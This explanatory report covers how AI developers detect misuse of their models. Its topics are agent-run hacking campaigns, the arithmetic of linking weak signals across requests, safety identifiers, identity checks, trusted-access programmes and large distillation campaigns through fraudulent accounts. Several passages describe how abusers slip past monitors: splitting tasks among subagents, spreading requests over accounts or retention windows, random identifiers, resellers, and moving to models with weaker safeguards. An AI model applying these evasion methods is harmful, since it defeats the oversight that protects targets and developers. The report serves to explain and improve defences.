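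Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the targets and the authorities. The company could warn the targets because the agents' requests showed whom the agents were attacking. An attacker who used the model only for general programming help would have revealed much less.

The second case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies, retailers and healthcare providers. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group worked on several things in parallel, such as reconnaissance of foreign governments' networks, research into flaws in security products, and the intrusions themselves.

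The group often had a lead agent break a job into parts and hand them to many subagents, which worked at the same time. This makes the job harder for a developer to recognize, because each subagent has a narrow technical task that may look routine. The group also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so that an agent could resume where an earlier one had stopped. When an agent loads these notes into a new session, they become part of a request that the developer can see, and the same list of targets in two sessions is good evidence that the sessions belong together.

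Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the group, but its investigators later found that the group had taken hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and tested newly discovered flaws in its own lab. When an agent does the work, each command's result usually goes back to the model, so the developer can learn about outcomes on machines it has no access to.

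The company banned the group's accounts and added monitoring for related activity. The bans cut off the group's access through those accounts, but the group still had the stolen records and working exploits.

Anthropic detected these cases and chose them as its most notable examples, not as typical misuse, so they are weak evidence of how many campaigns it misses. The same is true of a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company summarised each account's activity as a whole and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, not technical skill. Orchestration is hard to recognise in a single request. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the operation against roughly fifty organisations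 to argue similarly that safeguards that screen requests individually can miss an attack made up of several interactions that each look harmless.

### The arithmetic of linkage

A simple calculation shows how much linking an account's requests can help. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that one account sends only faintly suspicious requests, each 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. A single such request is almost worthless as evidence, since it raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker from 1 to about 1.2 in 100,000.

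Bayes' rule gives the effect of several requests together. It is easiest to use with odds, which here means the chance that the account belongs to an attacker divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, and each linked request multiplies them by 1.2. After *n* requests:

odds = (1 / 99,999) × 1.2ⁿ

To turn the odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

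| Linked requests | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.0012% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.006% |
| 20 | 38 | 0.04% |
| 40 | 1,470 | just under 1.5% |
| 80 | 2.16 million | about 96% |

With 40 linked requests, an analyst would have to open about 69 such accounts to find one attacker. At 64 requests, an account becomes more likely than not to belong to an attacker, and at 80, nearly every account would.

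Now suppose the attacker sends the same 80 requests from eight accounts, ten from each. If the developer examines each account separately, each has a probability of about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000, and no sensible threshold would flag any of them. The developer has received exactly the same text as before. If it later finds that one party controls all eight accounts, it can combine the requests and get back to about 96%. (The use of eight accounts might itself be suspicious.)

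Retention limits can split the evidence in the same way. If an attacker spread 80 requests evenly over four months, a 30-day log would contain only about 20 of them at any time, which would give a probability of 0.04%. A developer could avoid this by keeping a running score for each account after deleting the text. But OpenAI's documentation lists classifier outputs among the data in its abuse-monitoring logs, so the 30-day limit applies to them too by default.

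The calculation assumes that among attackers, one suspicious request makes the next no more or less likely, and that the same is true among ordinary users. Real traffic breaks this assumption in several ways.

Repetition is the most obvious problem. A stateless API receives the same conversation again with every turn, and software often sends many requests from one template. If the 80 requests were 20 different ones sent four times each, they would provide only about 20 pieces of evidence, and the probability would be 0.04%, not the 96% a monitor would calculate by counting every copy.

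An ordinary user's requests can also all look suspicious for the same reason. A security firm that tests its clients' systems may send hundreds of requests that resemble an attacker's. After the first few, the rest mostly confirm that the sender works in security, which the developer may already know from the system instructions. Multiplying the odds that the sender is a criminal by 1.2 for each request would eventually make the firm seem almost certainly criminal.

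Dependence between requests can also make the evidence stronger. Looking up a company's staff, writing a login page and sorting a list of passwords are each fairly common tasks. But when they occur in that order and target the same company, they are much more alarming than three separate scores would indicate. To monitor linked requests well, developers need to examine the sequence as well as add up the scores.

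The result is also very sensitive to the ratio. If each request were 1.1 times as likely to come from an attacker, instead of 1.2, 80 requests would give a probability of 2%. Nobody can measure such a ratio precisely for attackers who are rare and trying to look ordinary. The 96% illustrates how quickly weak evidence can accumulate, and is not an estimate of how well any real monitor performs.

The developer also has to link the right requests. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Suppose an account contains 80 requests from an attacker and 600 from its owner, and an attacker would be 0.98 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each of the owner's requests. If the developer multiplies all 680 ratios, the estimated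 probability that an attacker is using the account falls from 96%, based on the attacker's 80 requests alone, to about 0.01%.

Honest customers also routinely mix requests from many people, because thousands of end users may reach a model through one company's key. If one of those users sends 80 requests, the developer can pick them out only if the customer sends something extra, such as a safety identifier, a stable string that marks which end user each request came from.

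## Identifying the end users behind API traffic

One API key may carry requests from a single programmer or from a million people using a popular app. AI developers ask customers to send identifiers with their requests to tell these end users apart. They also check the identity of account holders before giving them access to some riskier capabilities.

### OpenAI's safety identifier

The accounting firm with the tax-help app could send OpenAI a safety identifier by adding one line to the code that forwards the woman's questions. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* asks customers to create the identifier by hashing the user's email address or username.

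A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same email address always gives the same string, but nobody can run the function backwards to recover the address. Someone who tries a product without logging in has no username to hash, so OpenAI suggests sending a session ID instead. A session ID normally represents a single visit, so someone who returned the next day without logging in would probably look like a new person.

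The customer also has to send the identifier separately to each API. OpenAI warns that identifiers do not carry over between APIs or sessions. If the accounting firm added a voice feature and its engineers forgot to include the identifier, her spoken questions would arrive without one.

The safety identifier replaced an older field called "user", which also affected prompt caching. Caching lets OpenAI reuse its calculations when a new prompt begins the same way as a recent one, and customers pay less for the repeated part. The saving depends on similar prompts reaching the same machine. In *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI explained that it chose the machine from the customer's organisation and a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens, and that the "user" value could influence the choice. One programmer replied that when many users share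 the same long system instructions, giving each user a different value could scatter their requests over several machines and lose the discount. A customer might therefore pay more if it identified its users to help OpenAI find abusers.

OpenAI then split the field into a cache key and a safety identifier. The programmer was still unimpressed, and said that anyone who had never heard of a user ID preventing a ban could choose whether to send one.

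### From a delayed answer to a permanent block

OpenAI has since given customers a better reason to send identifiers, which it recommends but does not require. It scores requests to GPT-5 for risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score high, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If high-scoring requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. The rules still refer to GPT-5, although the sample code beside them calls GPT-6.1 Terra.

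Identifiers let OpenAI act against one user. Its mildest step is to delay streaming, which shows an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. OpenAI holds back the answer while it runs more checks, then either releases it or stops the request before any text appears. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks the identifier from its models. It says it may currently restrict or block identifiers for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and that the criteria may change.

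OpenAI also makes an alert record available to the customer, with the identifier, a "warning" or "deactivation" label, and sometimes a reason. The accounting firm could look up the identifier in its own database to find the account, which might be used by a criminal or by a whole office sharing one password.

OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A customer that thinks a block is a mistake could presumably give the user a new identifier, but so could a customer protecting an abuser. Even if OpenAI blocks an identifier, the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

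### Twenty thousand users, five of them abusive

Suppose a company runs a chemistry tutoring app with 20,000 users, and five of them want to make a poison gas. Each honest user sends 10 requests a day, and OpenAI's classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 of these requests. Each of the five sends 20 requests a day that the classifier correctly flags. OpenAI therefore receives about 200,000 requests a day through one API key, with 100 correct flags and about 20 false ones.

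Without identifiers, OpenAI sees 120 flagged requests and cannot easily tell whether they came from five people or 120. It can refuse the flagged requests, but the five people can keep rephrasing them or ask for one harmless-looking step at a time. It can warn the company and hope that the company finds the culprits in its own logs, and if that fails, it can cut off the company.

Identifiers make the pattern obvious, because five strings have 20 flags each and about 20 others have one each. The benefit comes from linking weak evidence, as in the earlier calculation about an attacker's 80 requests.

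| OpenAI's choice | Abusive users cut off | Honest users cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse flagged requests only | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off the company | 5 | 19,995 |
| Block the five identifiers | 5, until they open new accounts | 0 |

OpenAI still has to choose a threshold, and false flags may not be spread as evenly as the example assumes. A chemistry teacher preparing lessons on the First World War might be falsely flagged three times a day. If OpenAI blocked any identifier with five flags, it would stop each of the five abusers within hours but would permanently block the teacher on the second day. If it instead required 20 flags in one day, the teacher would not be blocked, but each abuser could continue for a full day. Delayed streaming is useful for the cases in between, because an honest user only has to wait a short time.

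*API Policy Violation Warning*, an older thread on OpenAI's forum, describes a warning about an entire app, which had thousands of public users and sent no identifiers for them. The app's owner had not been screening every input, because screening slowed the app down, and worried that a fix might take more than 14 days. Someone suggested sending identifiers in the old "user" field, and the owner agreed to try it.

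### What other developers ask for

Anthropic's API has a similar optional field, "user_id", in the "metadata" block. Anthropic asks customers to use a random ID, a hash or another opaque string, and not to include names, email addresses or phone numbers. It says it may use the string to help detect abuse.

Anthropic is also testing a more detailed record called a user profile. According to Anthropic, a customer creates a profile for someone it serves and sends the profile's ID with each request. A profile can be "external", for an individual end user; "resold", for a company to which the customer resells Claude; or "internal", for the customer's own use. A resold profile can include the other company's name. These details are useful because Anthropic cannot tell from a bare string whether it represents a student or a business with thousands of users of its own.

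Google may have had no equivalent per-user identifier for some traffic. In *Feature request — per-end-user identifier (user_id) on Live API sessions and ephemeral tokens*, a customer building a voice app on Google's Live API complained that Google could isolate abuse only by project, so one bad user put the customer's whole API key at risk. The audio went straight from users' phones to Google, so the customer could not realistically check each utterance before Google received it. This account comes from a customer, not Google, and concerns one API.

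### Identifiers that pass through a gateway

Many customers reach models through a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. The gateway can pass on an identifier, change it or drop it.

OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that when a model provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter, a popular gateway, sends a hash that incorporates the customer's string for that user and never forwards the original. If the customer sends no string, all of its users share one identity with the provider, and a provider's block on one of them can affect the whole account. OpenRouter also lets customers register their end users and mark them inactive, but marking a user inactive does not stop that user's requests.

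Vercel, a web-hosting company with its own gateway, passes on the string its customer uses to identify an end user. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the string goes to OpenAI and Meta as a safety identifier and to Anthropic as a "user_id". If one provider fails and Vercel switches to another, it sends the same string with the request. OpenAI and Anthropic could then hold the same string for the same person, and could match their records if they compared them.

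If the accounting firm used a gateway to reach an OpenAI model, these are the records each party would need to put a name to her identifier:

| Who holds an identifier | Where it came from | Records needed to name her |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Its own hash of her email address | Its own |
| OpenRouter or Vercel | The firm | The firm's |
| OpenAI, through Vercel | The firm, passed on by Vercel | The firm's, and perhaps Vercel's to find the firm |
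| OpenAI, through OpenRouter | OpenRouter's new hash | OpenRouter's, then the firm's |

The table covers only the identifier, but the content of a request can also reveal who the user is. For example, if the firm attaches last year's tax return to her question, her name is probably on the first page.

Gateways can also introduce mistakes. In *AI Gateway*, a post on Vercel's forum, a customer reported that Vercel had forwarded an Anthropic-style "user_id" to OpenAI, which rejected values longer than 64 characters. The customer said Vercel then resent the request under its own OpenAI account without showing an error, although the customer had supplied an OpenAI key. If so, OpenAI would have recorded the request under the wrong account. According to Vercel's documentation, the gateway cuts longer strings to 64 characters for one API, so two users whose strings differ only after that point would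 have the same identifier.

### Checking who holds the account

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its newer models. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that verification would require a government-issued ID.

OpenAI now has separate checks for people and businesses and may ask for either or both. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a person needs a physical, unexpired ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. A business gives its legal name and address, and may also have to provide a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is allowed to act for it. OpenAI can check these details against official records and screen the business for risk.

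Passing the checks can give an organisation access to certain models, features or programmes, but some need further approval. The guide does not name the models. It says that an organisation that fails the checks can keep the access it already has.

If the accounting firm passed verification, OpenAI would know that the firm existed and might have seen a partner's passport, but it would learn nothing more about the woman using the app. Verification makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new company name, because the person behind the company would need someone else's ID.

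### Trusted access for security work

Trusted-access programmes give vetted users more help with requests that could come from an attacker or a hired tester. OpenAI announced one for cybersecurity in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and expanded it two months later. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's current version, Daybreak, has two levels of access, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three.

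| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations |
| Anthropic Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
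| Anthropic Specialized | Authorised tests of power grids and similar systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

OpenAI may ask Daybreak applicants about their organisation, security capabilities and planned work. Daybreak Blue makes models such as GPT-6 Sol refuse less often. Daybreak Red does the same for GPT-6.2 Astra and also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. Approval takes effect only when an administrator has switched on access and Daybreak is enabled for the request.

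Every access level in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and relaxes only their cyber safeguards. To get Red Team access, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A company's in-house team needs proof of a security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of its skill. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access together with the US government.

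Anthropic also requires applicants to protect their accounts. Defense access currently permits only API keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop permitting API keys on 15 December 2026. Red Team and Specialized access already require organisations to disable API keys. These rules would have made it harder for the criminal described earlier to use a stolen API key for about three weeks.

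Both companies avoid much of the difficulty of identifying end users by not letting customers pass their access on. OpenAI forbids the use of Daybreak in customer-facing products and directs companies that want to build them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic can approve a service in which a security firm's own staff use Claude and give clients only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but products that let customers prompt the model are ineligible.

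Under these rules, the end users are a smaller group, often employees of the approved organisation, instead of many unknown people. Anthropic still depends on the organisation's administrator to add the right people. Anthropic also cannot confirm from a request alone that the owner of a target system has agreed to a test.

Anthropic can directly verify some end users of other companies' products. Someone who uses Claude through a participating coding tool can ask the toolmaker for an enrolment link, sign in to Anthropic's portal and apply for Defense or Red Team access. The toolmaker still handles everything except identity verification. This gives Anthropic better evidence of who the user is than an identifying string chosen by the toolmaker, but only for users willing to apply.

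### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers biological work with OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The terms cover reporting channels for misconduct, controls against insiders who misuse their access, and a named person who oversees the programme. The organisation agrees to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

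The 24-hour rule is useful because the institution can see things that OpenAI cannot. A laboratory manager may notice that a researcher has ordered unusual materials or works alone at night, while OpenAI may see only reasonable questions about a protein. But the rule works only if the manager notices such signs and reports them.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised family of life-sciences models, has a separate programme. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the family in April, and by September eligible organisations around the world could apply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the company reviews an organisation's research and intended use, then decides which of two levels of access it qualifies for:

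- *Discovery* provides the existing Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday scientific work, with stricter monitoring than Research.
- *Research* provides GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

API access needs separate approval and covers only internal tools. A biotechnology firm could build an assistant for its own scientists but not sell it to others. OpenAI would know which organisation was responsible, and administrators would decide which employees could use the model. OpenAI would still have to rely on the firm's account of much of what those employees did with the answers.

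### Know-your-customer proposals

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules have long required banks to check who their customers are. Some people want similar checks for AI.

OpenAI already recommends know-your-customer (KYC) checks to companies that build on its API. Its *Safety best practices* advises them to make users register and log in. It adds that linking the service to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help, and that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. The company does the checking, so OpenAI need not learn users' names. Following the advice does not give the company access to more models.

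VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that a US rule on rented computing power could impose know-your-customer (KYC) duties on cloud companies, sellers of GPU time and AI platforms. VOVE ID is a vendor with a commercial interest in the idea. Under such a rule, providers would identify the business that pays for the computing. If that business were an accounting firm with a tax app, its provider would still not know who used the app.

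According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, the GUARD Act, a US bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots, would require every chatbot user to pass an identity check, including adults using a chatbot for work. The check would control access to the chatbot, so if the chatbot ran on another company's model, that company would learn who the user was only if the chatbot's operator passed the information on.

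### Evasion, exclusion and anonymity

The most obvious weakness of identifiers is that the customer chooses them. A customer could send a new random string with each request, which would make one abuser look like thousands of harmless users. OpenAI might notice that no user ever seemed to send a second request, but a careful customer could invent more plausible users. A customer could also send the same string for everyone, by mistake or out of laziness, and blocking one abuser would then block all 20,000 users of the chemistry app. Accurate strings protect an honest customer's business, but a dishonest customer has no such reason to send them. Identifiers are therefore much better for finding abusers among an honest company's users than for exposing an abusive company.

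A blocked user can also open a new account. OpenAI tells customers to prevent this, and its *Build with child safety in mind* suggests using usernames, email addresses and device IDs to spot repeat offenders. Requiring a credit card makes each new account harder to open. None of these measures would stop a determined group with many cards and devices, and networks of false accounts can also defeat identity checks. If people can use an app without logging in, a block may last only until their next visit.

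Hashing gives weaker privacy than it appears to. Someone with the accounting firm's strings and a million email addresses from an old data breach could hash the addresses in about a second on an ordinary computer and look for matches. OpenAI could do the same with any list of addresses it had. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, or by giving each user a random ID and keeping private the list that connects IDs to people. OpenAI's instructions don't mention a secret key, but Vercel suggests random IDs as one option.

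If two companies hash the same email address in the same way, they send OpenAI the same string, which could help it recognise a blocked person who moves from one app to another. Secret keys or random IDs protect privacy better, but the two strings would no longer match. A privacy-minded customer should probably still use them, since the blocked person could avoid the match anyway by signing up with a different email address.

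Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant had been locked out because of what they described as a language mismatch in the document-reading software. They were told that support staff could not reset the check or allow another attempt. OpenAI's current guide says that some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, but that staff cannot manually override a result. Anthropic lets rejected security applicants try again after seven days. Both companies can reply that rejected applicants keep their existing models. That is a fair answer for the accounting firm, but it doesn't help a security researcher whose work needs the restricted models.

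Some exclusions are deliberate. In an October 2026 version of its programme page, Anthropic said that it considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. An honest security firm could be excluded because of its location or its clients.

People who pass a check give up some anonymity. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification, a programmer in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* objected that a verification partner might go bankrupt or be hacked, exposing customers' biometric data. Anthropic, which uses Persona for its checks, says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but that promise covers only its own conduct and offers little reassurance about theft. A safety identifier requires much less from the end user, since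 a random string can be enough to block one person without a passport or face photograph.

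## Copying a model through networks of false accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but a competitor can distil a model without permission by sending it a large number of prompts and saving the answers.

Unauthorised distillation is hard to spot because the prompts are often harmless. A question about a spreadsheet looks the same whether the answer goes to an accountant or into a rival's training data. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that most leading developers of closed models ban the practice, and that Claude is not available in China.

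### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not published | Reasoning, grading of answers |
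| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not published | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but some of its requests were unusual. It had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that it could use the scores as the reward signal in training its own model. It also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its models to avoid such topics.

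The companies reached Claude through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to people who cannot buy it directly. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a large grey market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because companies that train models also buy their logs of customers' requests and Claude's answers.

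Sixteen million exchanges from 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Spread over a month, that would be 22 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Some accounts were used much more heavily, though. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

### Linking the accounts and naming the companies

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

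Volume and repetition are not suspicious on their own. The accounting firm with the tax-help app sends the same system instructions with every question, perhaps thousands of times a day. It would be much more suspicious if hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers sent the same instructions on the same schedule. A developer can notice this only by comparing accounts, as in the earlier calculation of an attacker splitting 80 requests among eight accounts.

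In DeepSeek's case, the accounts had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. This is good evidence that the accounts belonged to one network, but it doesn't show who was behind them, since a shared payment method might belong to a reseller with many customers.

Anthropic used other evidence to identify the companies. It traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata (information about a request other than its text, such as its network address). For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with evidence about the infrastructure behind the requests, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

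Because many AI companies were building coding agents at the time, a match with MiniMax's product plans would prove little on its own. A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence, provided that an outsider could not easily have faked it. Anthropic has not said which details matched or explained how it kept the resellers' unrelated customers out of its totals.

### What the companies already had

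Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns had gone on for "weeks to months". Anthropic did not publish start dates or say how long each campaign ran before the company noticed it.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The total of 13 million exchanges may therefore include some that took place while Anthropic was watching. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

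Banning the accounts stopped further copying through them, but the companies kept the answers they had saved. Klein called the resulting gains "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely. In later research, Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than were used in the campaigns it has disclosed. Detecting a campaign halfway through may therefore be too late to prevent much of the benefit.

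Google reported a faster response to a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Its systems recognised the campaign in real time, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The prompts included an instruction about which language Gemini should reason in, which probably made them easier to recognise than a request for data analysis. Google attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, but did not name any.

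### Larger campaigns after February

The disclosure did not stop the copying. In September 2026 Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
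| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. In two weeks in July alone, DeepSeek produced about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The later total includes at least 122 million exchanges that were not in the letter. Either most of the copying happened after 5 June, or Anthropic had missed most of it when it wrote the letter. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

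At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 requests a day per account, enough to make an individual account look odd. Other companies used methods that are harder to recognise from volume and repetition.

Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. They also saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. These requests came from ordinary users, so they were as varied as normal use.

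The forwarding also gave Anthropic data from people who did not know they were using Claude. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek. Another DeepSeek user's requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer of such records doesn't have to send the model any requests, so the developer may have no suspicious traffic to find. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases because SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the records.

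### Sharing evidence between companies

When a company copies several models at once, each developer has only part of the evidence. Cloud companies hold another part, since resellers also buy access through them. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. These are traces, such as network addresses, that other companies can look for in their own records.

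Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic believes that antitrust rules make this harder and has asked Congress to help. Sharing could make detection faster, but if one developer wrongly flagged a customer and the others acted on the warning, the customer could lose access to several leading models at once.

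OpenAI made similar accusations before Anthropic did. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, it said it had observed accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third parties that hid where the requests came from, The News reported. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

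In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation and told federal departments to share intelligence with US developers. The Next Web pointed out that the memo announced no sanctions. Uren mocked its promise to "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable, and expects government action to have little effect on such a profitable market.

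In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory called *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the activity dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also urged model developers, cloud companies and API resellers to compare their records. Anthropic's list of seven companies includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun.

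The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek could not have used either model in that period, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

### Denials and doubts

TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond publicly when Anthropic first accused them. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The second point is true, but it does not rebut the charge of using false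 accounts.

The ministry was responding to a dispute over Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The September advisory repeated the accusation. But Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign refers mostly to Opus, a less capable line of models, and does not mention Fable.

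Outsiders are unlikely to settle such disputes by examining the finished models. In *The API Is a Two-Way Mirror*, the pseudonymous writer obsecurus argues that similar answers from two models can suggest copying but cannot confirm it, because the accused company does not publish its training data. The burden of proof therefore falls on the accuser.

Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which are better evidence than a resemblance between models, but outsiders cannot check them. The company said it was publishing its February findings to make the evidence available to everyone concerned, but it released totals and descriptions rather than the underlying records. Its September report lists web domains and a network address for a dating-app scam, but no comparable indicators for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic could let independent auditors examine the records confidentially,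 much as it let outside researchers study Claude conversations.

Critics also question Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who accuses the company of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which it already supported and which hamper some of its rivals.

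Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty" over its own use of training data, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*. Music publishers are suing the company, alleging that it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Even if these complaints make Anthropic less deserving of sympathy, they are not evidence that the false accounts didn't exist. Musk's own AI company, xAI, has made accusations like Anthropic's against Chinese companies, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood.

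Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the campaigns, since OpenAI, Google and the US government also report large-scale copying. But the accusers have similar interests and share information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. The exact totals, and how much of each Chinese model's ability came from Claude, are much less certain.

### Making copied answers less useful

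Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can ban the accounts together. It has also built classifiers to detect distillation and can require identity checks when it finds signs of resale. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes saved answers less useful for training another model.

Stronger safeguards on one model can also shift copying to other models. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up when Fable's safeguards interfered. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

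The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Google says it already has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. But an honest customer may look like a copier. A university team that opens a new account to test a model on 50,000 similar questions would show two of the agencies' warning signs: heavy use from a new account and unusually high volume. If the developer secretly altered the answers, the team might publish false results about the model.

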